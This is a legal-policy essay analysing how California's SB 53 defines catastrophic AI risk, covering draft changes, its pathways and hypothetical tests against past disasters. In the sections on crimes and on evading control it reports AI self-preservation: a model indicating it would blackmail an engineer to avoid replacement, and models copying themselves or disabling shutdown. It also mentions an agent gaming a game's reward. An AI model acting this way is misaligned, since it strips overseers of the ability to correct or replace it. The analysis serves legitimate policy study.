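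The July text referred to an incident "involving a dangerous capability", and defined such a capability as a model's capacity to do something on the list. The September text requires an incident in which the model actually does it. The July definition also applied to any general-purpose model from a large developer, whereas the September one applies only to models above 10^26 operations.

The rules on exclusions and reportable incidents changed at the same time. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary by the forum writer tlevin, marks the exclusions for public information and federal activity as new. It also marks as new the condition that a theft of model weights or a loss of control must result in death or bodily injury before a developer has to report it. In July, the bill required developers to report a theft of the weights even if it harmed nobody.

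### A run of thefts worth $1.2 billion

Suppose a criminal gang breaks into the payment systems of twelve banks over eight months and steals $100 million from each. A frontier model finds the weak points and writes the malware, but gang members choose the targets and direct every step. The developer could have foreseen this sort of use, and the model contributed materially to the thefts.

Under the July 8 text:

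1. The loss is $1.2 billion of rights in money, which is above the figure.
2. The twelve thefts belong to one scheme, so they count together.
3. The model assisted in cyberattacks, which is on the list.

The thefts therefore count. Under the September 5 text, the stolen money is still very probably a loss of property, but the thefts don't count, for two reasons. First, if each break-in is a separate incident, the largest loss is $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Second, the gang directed the model throughout, so the model did not attack or steal without meaningful oversight. Treating the twelve thefts as one incident would fix only the first problem.

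The outcome changes if the gang makes one big theft instead of twelve, or if the model acts alone.

| Thefts that total $1.2 billion | RAISE Act, June | SB 53, July 8 | SB 53, September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang directs the model, twelve thefts | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Gang directs the model, one theft | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Model acts unsupervised, twelve thefts | Probably inside | Inside | Outside |
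| Model acts unsupervised, one theft | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The third row's result for New York is only probable because the RAISE Act had no rule about separate incidents, so a court would have had to decide whether to count them together. California's result in the same row could change if a court treated the twelve linked break-ins as a single incident.

Even the July text would probably not have covered the thefts if the gang had used the model only to write convincing letters to elderly savers. Assistance alone counted only for weapons and cyberattacks, and the item on theft required the model to act with limited human intervention.

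Both versions of SB 53 used the same dollar figure, and the halved casualty figure is irrelevant here because the thefts hurt nobody. The last two columns therefore differ only because of the pathways and the single-incident rule.

### What the opponents said about the definition

In July, the committee printed long extracts from two industry letters. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" and said it lacked clear and objective thresholds, although the definition contained two numbers. The group also criticised the phrase "materially likely" and a $100 million threshold for computing costs. Neither was in the July 8 text, so parts of the letter may have been about another draft.

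The letter's complaint about evasion of control is better. It called this an abstract risk with no technical criteria, and said companies might face investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. The September text requires that the model actually evade control in the incident, but still does not define evasion.

Writing for a coalition of trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) came closer to the low-threshold objection. It said the definition seemed to include risks that already exist, and compared them with ransomware attacks, which can already cause deaths and large losses. It added that ordinary software could already "assist in a cyberattack". CalChamber asked for a focus on marginal risk, as recommended by a working group Newsom set up after his veto.

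The committee thought the bill already had it because, in its view, everything on the list had required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. That is plausible for a nerve agent but hard to believe of extortion or theft by deception, which people without much education have committed for centuries. CalChamber had the stronger argument, at least for the crimes. The committee could reply that a model might commit such crimes largely by itself, which older software could not do, but then the new element would be autonomy rather than expertise.

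The coalition also got much of what it wanted removed. The September text dropped schemes and courses of conduct, and its three exclusions broadly match ones the coalition had requested. The coalition had asked to remove cyber threats, but the text removed only assisted attacks. It kept blackmail as extortion and theft by deception as "theft by false pretense".

Neither letter described 100 casualties or $1 billion as too low. By September the casualty figure was 50, and CalChamber, the technology trade group TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In the committee's extracts from their new letter, the groups criticise the focus on large developers, the reporting rules, the penalties and the protection of trade secrets. They also call the whistleblower standard subjective, because it depends on a "specific and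 substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The extracts contain no complaint about the casualty figure or the pathways. According to CalMatters' record of the hearing, CalChamber's representative thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to the letter, and speakers for TechNet and Chamber of Progress endorsed her comments.

### A lower figure and a narrower list

Over the summer of 2025, SB 53 became broader for some harms and narrower for others, although the change in its casualty figure alone would have made it broader. The September text covers a case where a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 70 people, which the July 8 text did not. But it no longer covers a case where a human hacker uses a model's help to shut down hospitals and 5,000 patients die.

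For purely financial losses, the threshold stayed at $1 billion, while the kinds of loss that count, the ways of adding them up and most of the pathways became narrower. The lower casualty threshold adds incidents with between 51 and 100 deaths and serious injuries, but only if they occur through a listed pathway, so the aircraft crash is still excluded. Halving the casualty threshold therefore gave less new support than it seems to for the objection that the threshold is too low. The September changes also removed some of the more ordinary losses, such as a gang's thefts and a fall in share prices.

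But the September text also leaves out some extraordinary disasters. At the hearing on September 11, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener for the worst scenario he had in mind. CalMatters reported that his examples included models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system" or the electric grid. Those examples fit the July pathway better than the one in the bill he was presenting.

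## What SB 53 counts, pathway by pathway

SB 53 leaves most of the words in its pathways undefined. The text in AGORA defines "property" and "model weight" but not "cyberattack", "chemical weapon" or "evading". Developers' lawyers therefore have to interpret the undefined words using ordinary English, related areas of law and the rest of the act. They could reasonably disagree on several points about whether a large accident counts.

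### Expert help with weapons

The weapons pathway applies when a frontier model gives "expert-level assistance" with the "creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. It applies even if a person directs the model at every step. The model's own purpose is irrelevant, so the pathway also covers a model that a terrorist tricks into helping.

"Expert-level" most naturally describes the quality of the help, which must be what a trained chemist or virologist could give, whoever receives it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens in less than an hour. The chatbots also produced detailed protocols for making the pathogens, which is much closer to what an expert would contribute than identifying them, which a good encyclopedia could help with.

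In another of the committee's examples, researchers modified an AI system for designing drugs, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, which few experts could match. SB 53 would not cover this system, whatever harm followed, because it is specialised and not a general-purpose model.

"Creation or release" includes dispersal. If a terrorist buys a finished nerve agent and gets instructions from a model for spreading it through a building, the model has helped with a release. Help with smuggling the agent fits the phrase less well, and help with choosing a target probably doesn't fit it at all.

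The exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size, so a recipe that people can get only from a smaller chatbot does not count as public. A method printed in a textbook is clearly excluded. But suppose the steps are scattered across forty papers, and the model puts them in order, supplies a missing one and works out why the user's last batch failed. Each fact may be public, but nobody has published anything in a similar form. Troubleshooting seems especially hard to exclude, because it responds to problems specific to one user's batch that no published source covers.

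SB 1047's version of this exclusion applied only to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. SB 53's version is somewhat wider because it doesn't mention an ordinary person, so information in a specialist journal may be public enough.

### What a court might call a chemical weapon

Many ordinary chemicals can kill, so which chemical deaths SB 53 counts depends largely on what "chemical weapon" means. The most useful precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her closest friend's baby. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend nearly always noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements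 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which counts almost any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a peaceful purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct. The majority reasoned that an educated speaker of English would not say she had used a chemical weapon, because the meaning of that phrase depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances. The same chemicals might be chemical weapons if somebody used them to poison a city's water supply.

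A California court interpreting SB 53 would not have to follow *Bond*, and one of the majority's main reasons would not apply. The justices were reluctant to read a federal statute as taking over local crimes that states normally punish, but SB 53 is a state statute. It also requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which favours a wider meaning.

The best objection to *Bond* doesn't apply to SB 53. Justice Scalia complained that the majority had replaced the federal statute's own clear definition with ordinary meaning. SB 53 has no definition to replace, so a court would have to start from ordinary meaning.

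The choice matters less than it might, because the threshold already excludes minor injuries like the burnt thumb in *Bond*. If a poisoner uses a model's expert advice to put an industrial chemical in a reservoir and 60 people die, the chemical is a weapon on either approach. If a drug dealer uses similar advice to make pills and a bad batch kills 60 people at a festival, a very liberal reading might cover the pills, since the dealer made a lethal chemical illegally. On *Bond*'s reasoning, the pills are not a weapon, because the dealer was selling them, not attacking anyone.

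*Bond*'s approach seems better. The act's findings refer to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so a liberal reading that serves its purposes need not cover contaminated drugs. A chlorine leak at a badly run water plant would fall outside the act for the same reason, even if a model had given the operators expert advice.

### Acting with no meaningful human oversight

The second pathway, for cyberattacks and the four listed crimes, applies only if there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

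One meaningful form of human involvement is enough to take the conduct outside this pathway. An engineer who reads and approves each command clearly provides it, while a manager who gets a weekly summary of ten thousand actions clearly does not. Because the involvement must be "meaningful", a company presumably can't rely on an employee who clicks "approve" without reading. Cases in between are harder, such as an operator who watches a live log but would have only seconds to notice a problem.

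The text does not require the supervising human to be well-intentioned. A criminal who steers a model through an attack is supervising it, so the attack falls outside this pathway even if it kills thousands of people. SB 1047 would have counted some of these attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53's approach is defensible, since the criminal is responsible and existing law already applies to him, but it has the odd result of excluding a harm from the definition because a gang supervised the model closely.

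If a criminal tells a model to shut down a hospital network and then goes to bed, the attack should probably count, because nobody oversaw it even though a human gave the order. Otherwise, only attacks that a model started on its own initiative would count, and the act has no such requirement.

Breaking into a company's computers, encrypting its files for ransom, and flooding a server with traffic until it fails are all clearly cyberattacks. It is less clear whether the word "cyberattack" requires a hostile purpose. Suppose an unsupervised model maintains the software on a million office computers and sends out a faulty update that crashes them all. The effects resemble those of an attack, and the as-if-human test would not help exclude the update, because the act applies that test only to the four crimes. But people don't normally call a faulty update an attack, and a court that followed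 ordinary usage would exclude it. This is the most important question about the word for the low-threshold objection, because critics have accidents like this in mind.

A model might also do deliberate damage through access it already has, for example by wiping a company's systems after the company gave it the passwords. A court could accept this as a cyberattack, since security specialists talk of "insider attacks" by employees, but a definition based on unauthorised access might not cover it.

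Attacks on many victims raise a further problem, because the losses must come from a single incident. A self-spreading program that hits 5,000 companies in a day looks like one incident, but it is much less clear whether 5,000 copies of a model, each attacking a different company, would also count as one. SB 53 has no rule for counting harm from one model across many separate deployments, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem.

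### The four crimes and the gaps between them

Conduct that isn't a cyberattack has to pass the as-if-human test for murder, assault, extortion or theft. SB 53 doesn't mention the Penal Code at this point, but California's own definitions are the natural ones for a California statute. In outline they are:

| Crime | What the person does | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawfully kills someone | Malice, which is either an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for life in doing something the person knows to be dangerous to life |
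| Assault | Attempts to injure someone violently, with the present ability to do so; nobody has to be hurt | A wilful act, with knowledge of the facts that make force against a person its probable and direct result |
| Extortion | Gets property, something else of value or an official act from someone who agrees because of force or fear | An intention to use the force or fear to get it |
| Theft | Takes another person's property, or obtains it through a false statement that the owner relies on | An intention to deprive the owner of it or, for false pretense, to defraud |

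The legal definition of a crime can be narrower than its everyday meaning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test in which researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 information that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model's response indicated that it would blackmail him. Most people would call that attempted extortion, but lawyers would have to argue over whether staying in service is something "of value".

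SB 53's list omits several serious crimes. It leaves out manslaughter, which is unlawful killing without malice, and arson, which is the wilful and malicious burning of property. It also leaves out California's lesser offence of reckless burning, and vandalism, which covers other malicious damage.

The list therefore has two crimes against people and two ways of obtaining property, but no crime of destroying property, even though the definition counts "damage to" property. If an unsupervised model used a warehouse's robots to smash $1.5 billion of computer chips, the act would be vandalism if a human did it. As with arson, the loss would count only through another pathway.

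### A reckless $2 billion fire

Suppose a landowner lets a frontier model manage controlled burns (small fires set to clear dry brush) without supervision. One morning, the model logs a warning of strong winds but starts the burn anyway because the schedule has no later slot. The fire escapes and destroys $2 billion of homes in a town that everyone has already left.

The fire falls outside this pathway, even though the loss is twice the threshold and comes from a single incident with no human oversight. A person who ignored the forecast in this way might well have committed the crime of recklessly causing a fire, but that crime isn't on the list. Nobody died, so there was no murder. Burning brush near an empty town is not an attempt to injure anyone, so there was no assault. Extortion and theft both involve getting something, and the model got nothing. SB 1047 accepted recklessness and set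 its threshold at $500 million, so it could have counted the same fire.

Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| What happens | Likely crime if a human did it | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| The model recklessly burns the empty town | Recklessly causing a fire | No |
| The model burns the empty town on purpose | Arson | No |
| The reckless fire kills 60 people, and the model had no information that anyone was there | Manslaughter | No |
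| The reckless fire kills one person, and the log shows that the model had registered people in its path | Arguably murder | Arguably yes |

One death might count where sixty do not because murder includes some extremely reckless killings, in which the killer knows that the act endangers life and goes ahead regardless. Once an incident involves conduct that would be murder, the $2 billion of property damage is enough to meet the damage threshold, because SB 53 does not require the kind of crime to match the kind of loss. Deliberate arson can also qualify this way, because a death in the course of arson is usually murder in California even if the arsonist meant to hurt nobody.

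So the list excludes most reckless accidents, but not all of them.

### Whether a model can have a guilty mind

Each of the four crimes depends on a state of mind, and it is unclear whether a model has one. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) argues that attributing an act to an AI system is relatively simple, but attributing a mental state is much harder. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a technical reason. Programmers wrote explicit beliefs, desires and intentions into some older kinds of agent, where an investigator could read them, but agents that learn from data contain no explicit record of this kind.

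SB 53 requires a court to suppose that a human had committed the conduct, but doesn't specify that human's mental state. If the court always supposes a guilty mind, every fatal accident counts as murder and every mistaken payment counts as theft, but if it always supposes an innocent one, the four crimes never apply.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, propose a rule that would fill this gap. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes their view that the law "should ascribe intentions to AI programs", including an intention to bring about foreseeable outcomes. Courts would not have to inquire into what goes on inside a model, but the rule would greatly widen SB 53. If a model started a fire that might foreseeably reach an occupied town, it would count as intending the deaths, and killings that would be manslaughter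 if a human committed them would count as murder. SB 53 would then cover much of the manslaughter that the legislature left off its list.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also criticises this way of thinking as a "duck test", arguing that software does not become an agent in law just by acting like one.

Others think a model could meet a suitable definition of intent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Duff's definition, under which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. For an agent that developers train by rewarding some outcomes over others, the reward might stand in for wanting, and the agent's learned tendency to choose whatever leads to the reward might stand in for belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far, since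 a simple agent of this kind has no model of what its actions will cause.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses the work of Lagioia and Sartor, who also argue that an AI system can have enough of a guilty mind to commit a crime. They treat intent as following from an agent's beliefs and desires. This account seems to fit older agents with explicit intentions better than current models.

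Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for "law-following AI" relies on a similar comparison with humans. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates it, advanced agents should have a general obligation to obey the law, and designers should make them refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their users. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a version that avoids rewriting every law for machines by having agents refrain from anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it.

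The comparison is easier to use when designing a model than when applying SB 53. A designer can make a model refuse doubtful actions, and it may not matter much whether a refused payment would have been theft. SB 53 uses the comparison to classify harms, so whoever applies the law has to decide the doubtful cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that human-centred concepts like intent may require amendments to the law.

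Until then, the most workable approach is probably to ask what a jury would infer about a human who had left the same record of messages, logs and actions. Juries already have to infer a human defendant's state of mind from evidence. If a model invents an invoice and sends it to a customer, the record is good evidence of intent to deceive. If it pays the wrong account because of one mistaken digit, the record suggests an error. In the last version of the fire, the log entry about people in the fire's path is evidence of knowledge. This approach excludes honest mistakes without making the four crimes meaningless. Its main weakness is that the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its action.

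*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the question of whose mental state a court should evaluate when someone hands a decision to a model. SB 53 mostly avoids this question because the pathway applies only when no human is meaningfully involved. But the question still arises if a person launches an attack and leaves.

### Evading control

The third pathway, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", has the shortest definition. It requires no crime, attack or weapon, and it applies even if people are closely supervising the model. Once a model has evaded control, any kind of harm can count if it is large enough and arises from the incident.

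Specialists do not agree on what losing control of a model means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions in the literature for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no common one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses a narrow definition that covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses a much broader one, which requires only that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

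Stix and colleagues sort such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They call an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. SB 53 sets thresholds for the amount of harm but has no condition about how hard the event is to stop, so a model that escapes control for ten minutes and does $1.1 billion of damage would qualify. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) criticises the act for having no operationally complete definition of loss of control.

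On a narrow reading of "evading", the model must escape or defeat the means by which people control it. It might copy itself to an outside server, disable a shutdown mechanism or hide its actions from a monitor. On a broad reading, any agent that disregards its instructions has evaded control. The readings diverge quickly:

| What the model does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself to an outside server before a shutdown | Evades | Evades |
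| Keeps working after its user orders it to stop | Probably evades | Evades |
| Deletes a database that its user told it to leave alone | Does not evade | Evades |
| Writes malware for a user who has got round the developer's safeguards | Does not evade | Arguably evades the developer's control |

The act's findings give the broad reading some support. They list loss of control among the risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and a malfunctioning agent need not be trying to escape. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also classed loss of control as a malfunction. One of its examples was a program that collected points in a boat-racing game by going in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire. Its makers had not expected this behavior, but the program was not evading anyone. The instruction to construe the act liberally also supports this reading.

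But the narrow reading fits the words better. "Evading" suggests getting away from something, and an agent that misapplies an instruction while its user watches hasn't done that. The act uses a different phrase, "loss of control", for reportable incidents, which suggests that the legislature saw a difference between the two. The committee likewise introduced evasion of human oversight as "beyond malfunctions". Its examples included a model that was due for replacement and put its own code on the computer meant for the new version.

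The rest of the list also gives a reason to reject the broad reading, under which disobedience is enough. A model that causes damage has usually broken some instruction, so the careful choice of four crimes would matter much less. A person who gets a model to assist with a cyberattack has often bypassed the developer's rules, so the broad reading might even bring back the assisted attacks that the September text removed.

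The broad reading would also bring accidents back under the act. The aircraft that killed 60 people falls outside it because the model was doing what the engineers asked. But if they had told the model to take every load from a certified table and it had used its own estimate for one, then on the broad reading it would have evaded its users' control and the crash would count. The $2 billion brush fire would also count if the landowner had told the model never to burn in high winds. These are ordinary engineering and safety failures, and almost any workplace has instructions that somebody could disregard.

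A sensible test would be whether the model did something that kept people from noticing or stopping its conduct. That would cover ignoring an order to stop, but not getting a load wrong.

### Material contribution

A developer can materially contribute to the harm by storing the model, as well as by developing, using or deploying it, so it has to consider theft. If poor security lets someone steal a model and use it to make a nerve agent, the developer's storage of the model may have contributed to the deaths.

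The act does not specify how large a material contribution has to be. QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a copy of a Vox article, expected courts to work out how to determine fault. "Material contribution" probably covers one important cause among several. Giving a terrorist the one difficult step in making a weapon seems material even if he already knows the rest, but only proofreading his notes does not.

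The separate exclusion for combinations with other software adds little to this condition. Suppose a security company uses a frontier model to write the help messages in its firewall, and the firewall then fails because of an old bug. The model did not contribute to the loss, so the main definition would normally exclude the loss anyway.

### Lost income, shares and the federal government

Stolen money, wrecked machinery and destroyed data all seem to count as "damage to, or loss of, property". It is less clear whether lost business income does. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a payments network. Restoring the network costs $300 million, and shops lose $900 million in sales. These losses total $1.2 billion, but they exceed the $1 billion threshold only if the lost sales count.

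Summaries of the act describe the loss differently. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it "economic damages", which would include lost sales, while Goodwin called it "property damage", which probably would not. The statute's own wording is closer to Goodwin's. A shop does not own next week's sales, so if they don't happen, it has lost an opportunity rather than property.

Lost income probably does not count, although the equity exclusion offers an argument that it does. If the act covered only things that someone destroys or takes, it would have little need to exclude a fall in share prices. Since the legislature excluded only this one financial loss, others might count. But legislators often add a clause just to remove doubt, and the opponents' concern about share prices would be enough to explain this one. Contracts are harder to classify, because a contract is often a form of intangible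 property, and an outage might destroy its value.

The equity exclusion applies only to a loss of value, so it would not cover the theft of $1.2 billion of shares by a model. It also doesn't apply to other investments, such as bonds.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity would apply if the US military used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed 60 people. It wouldn't apply to an unlawful strike, and it doesn't mention state police or foreign armies. Under another clause, the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. That clause isn't limited to the definition of catastrophic risk, so it could also remove duties the act imposes.

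### No yearly review

Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the act's definitions, which Goodwin lists as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review covers which companies and models fall under the act, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines which harms count.

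The act also does not adjust its $1 billion figure for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its own. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money. The legislature can amend the definition at any time, but no official has a duty to recommend a change.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice, so an amendment would have to change both definitions. The second, in the chapter on whistleblowers, applies to foundation models of any size, not just frontier models. An employee can therefore warn about a catastrophic risk from a smaller model, even if the developer's published framework doesn't have to cover it.

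### Which pathways exclude the most

The pathways differ a good deal in how many ordinary accidents and losses they keep out. In order, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. **Weapons.** Industrial accidents and commercial losses almost never involve a CBRN weapon, and the model must also have given expert-level help that the public could not get in much the same form elsewhere. The uncertainty about what makes a chemical a weapon affects only a few unusual cases.
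2. **The four crimes.** The required states of mind exclude honest mistakes and most reckless ones, while the oversight condition excludes crimes that people direct. Theft is the weak point, because fraud is an ordinary kind of loss even if a model commits it alone.
3. **Cyberattacks.** The same oversight condition applies, but the act has no express requirement about state of mind and no limit on the target. If a court decided that an attack needs no hostile purpose, large software failures could count.
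4. **Evading control.** On the broad reading, this excludes very little beyond accidents in which the model followed its instructions. On the narrow reading it would move up to second place, because ordinary accidents do not involve software that escapes or resists being stopped.

The last pathway is the loosest, and it matters most because the act joins the pathways with "or". A fire that fits none of the other pathways still counts if the model evaded control.

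## Past disasters and losses measured against both definitions

None of the nine events below involved a frontier model. To see which of them the definitions would cover, we assume that a frontier model played the decisive part in each, by giving terrorists expertise they lacked, breaking into a company's network, or running in place of the software that failed.

Suppose also that the event happened in California, that the developer could have foreseen it, that the model contributed materially to it and that no exclusion applies. The location matters because SB 1047 relied on California's Penal Code, and the state's Legislature defined critical infrastructure by the effects of losing it "in the state".

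For attacks and thefts, the answer can depend on whether a model acted *alone*, with no meaningful human oversight, or people *directed* it at every step. The table gives both answers where they differ.

The test keeps the size of each harm fixed, although a model might have made it much larger or smaller. It also treats SB 53 as if it classified past events, when the act is about risks that a developer can foresee. Nine hand-picked events can't show how often such harms occur.

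| Event | Figure met? | SB 1047 pathway met? | SB 53 pathway met? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Yes, under both | Yes | Yes | "serious injury" |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | SB 1047: unclear. SB 53: probably not | Yes | Yes | "mass casualties"; "more than 50 people" |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | Yes, under both | Yes, alone or directed | Alone only | "no meaningful human oversight" |
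| Change Healthcare attack, 2024 | SB 1047: yes. SB 53: unclear | Yes, alone or directed | Alone only | "property"; "no meaningful human oversight" |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | SB 1047: probably. SB 53: probably not | Alone only | Alone only | "property"; "critical infrastructure" |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | Yes, under both | Alone only | Alone only | "theft"; "no meaningful human oversight" |
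| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | SB 1047: probably. SB 53: probably not | Only on a wide reading of the catch-all clause | Probably not | "cyberattack" |
| Lion Air 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Yes, under both | Arguably | Probably not | "gross negligence"; "evading" |
| Knight Capital trading failure, 2012 | No, under either | No | Probably not | "$500 million"; "evading" |

### Sarin and anthrax

On March 20, 1995, five members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) reports 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* cites police figures of 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports.

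The deaths alone would leave the attack far below SB 53's threshold of 50, but adding the severe injuries Byers reports brings the total to 66. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and some of the moderately affected people might qualify too, especially if their symptoms lasted. The total would fall short only if a court treated each train as a separate incident, which seems wrong because the sect carried out a single plan in one rush hour.

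The Tokyo attack was the largest terrorist attack on civilians with a military nerve agent in modern times, and on Byers's numbers it clears the threshold by only 16 people. It would have missed the threshold of more than 100 in SB 53's July 2025 draft unless many moderate cases counted as serious. If the lower threshold were raised again for every pathway, a repeat of the attack might not count as a catastrophe.

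The same sect had killed 8 people and injured about 660 with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. That attack would count only if at least 43 of the injuries were serious. Governments have killed far more people with chemical weapons, as Iraq did at Halabja in 1988, but outside war there have been very few attacks that could count under this pathway.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Even if every illness was serious, the 22 casualties are less than half the number SB 53 requires. The letters contaminated postal buildings and offices, and estimates of the total cost range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion. The attacks could meet the dollar threshold only if the highest estimates are right, cleaning a building counts as damage to property, and two batches of letters sent three weeks apart count as a single incident.

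Under SB 1047, which had no dollar figure for weapons, the result depends on whether 22 casualties are "mass casualties".

The figure therefore looks high for weapons. The anthrax letters frightened a whole country, and a model that helped make the anthrax would satisfy the pathway, but the attack would probably still fall outside SB 53.

### Three cyberattacks, and the sales they prevented

The NotPetya malware hit at least 65 countries in June 2017. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of the costliest cyber events since 1998, uses a White House estimate of $10 billion in losses. Johansmeyer sets aside a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from the research organisation RAND as too extreme at both ends.

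These estimates of economic loss include lost sales, which SB 53 probably does not count. But even if three quarters of the $10 billion were lost sales, $2.5 billion would remain, so NotPetya very probably meets the dollar threshold.

The pathway requirement is harder to apply to NotPetya, which spread by itself with nobody in control once someone released it. SB 53's test, however, is whether the *model* acted without oversight, and malware written by a model is not the model. If military officers had told a model what to write, checked the result and released it themselves, they would have supervised everything the model did. SB 53 would then leave out the costliest event on Johansmeyer's list since 2008. SB 1047 would have counted it as an attack on critical infrastructure, since working malware is surely at least as useful as "precise instructions".

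In February 2024, criminals used ransomware to disable Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for a large part of American medicine. Johansmeyer's figure of $1.6 billion is the top of a forecast made that April by the company's owner, UnitedHealth, which expected to lose between $1.35 billion and $1.6 billion that year. If more than $600 million of the $1.6 billion was lost business, less than $1 billion was property loss. The forecast also omits any losses to hospitals and pharmacies, so the entry in the table is "unclear".

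SB 1047 leaves much less doubt. The system that pays hospitals is a good example of critical infrastructure, so the attack would have counted even if the criminals had directed a model that gave them precise instructions.

A cyberattack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Most of this was lost production at the company and its suppliers.

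Whether SB 53 would cover an attack like this by an unsupervised model depends more on the meaning of "property" than on any of the pathways. If lost production counts as lost property, the attack is well within the statute. Otherwise, the repairs and destroyed data would have to cost more than $1 billion by themselves, which seems unlikely.

The attack on the carmaker would probably have met SB 1047's damage threshold, which applied to "damage", not just property damage. A carmaker is not critical infrastructure under the bill, so the cyberattack provision would not have covered an attack directed by people. If a model had carried out the attack largely unsupervised, the crime provision would have covered it.

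### The $1.4 billion theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) explains that several people had to approve any change to the exchange's offline wallet, and that the thieves tricked them into approving a disguised change that handed over control.

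This is the least doubtful of the large losses. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, and the thieves actually took it, so we don't need to decide whether lost income or falls in share prices count. Beyer gives the amount as both $1.43 billion and $1.44 billion, and either is well above the threshold.

If a model acting without human oversight had deceived the approvers, its conduct would have counted as theft under both definitions. If North Korean officers had directed the model, SB 53 would exclude the loss. SB 1047 would have excluded it too, unless the exchange was critical infrastructure, which is hard to argue for a single cryptocurrency business.

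Critics of the dollar figures could usefully cite this example. People caused a real loss of more than $1 billion by fairly familiar methods, and the loss would fall under SB 53 if the only difference were that a model had acted alone.

### Three accidents

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The analytics firm Cyence's best estimate of the cost is $1.7 billion, within a range of $1 billion to $3 billion, while Parametrix, another analytics firm, put it at $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer chose $1.7 billion, largely because Parametrix's figure fits badly with what insurers expected to pay. Much of the cost was lost business, such as cancelled flights, and most of the computers worked again once someone had removed the bad file, so property damage was probably under $1 billion.

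The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* lists the outage with three other recent events but describes only the other three as attacks. That matches the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack", and crashing a computer by mistake is not one of SB 53's four crimes. The outage probably would not have met SB 1047's crime item either, because California's computer crimes mostly require a person to act knowingly. But it disrupted hospitals and emergency call centres, so SB 1047's catch-all might have covered it if severity alone was enough.

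The Lion Air crash is much harder to exclude. In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so the flight-control software pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots raised it.

If a copilot had done what the software did, investigators would have suspected murder until his instruments showed that he thought the aircraft was about to stall and was trying to save it, which is neither murder nor assault. He might still have been grossly negligent, because the aircraft had a second sensor that disagreed with the first, and the software never compared them. Coverage under SB 1047 would then have depended on whether human oversight was "limited" when two pilots were at the controls but Boeing had left the software out of their manuals.

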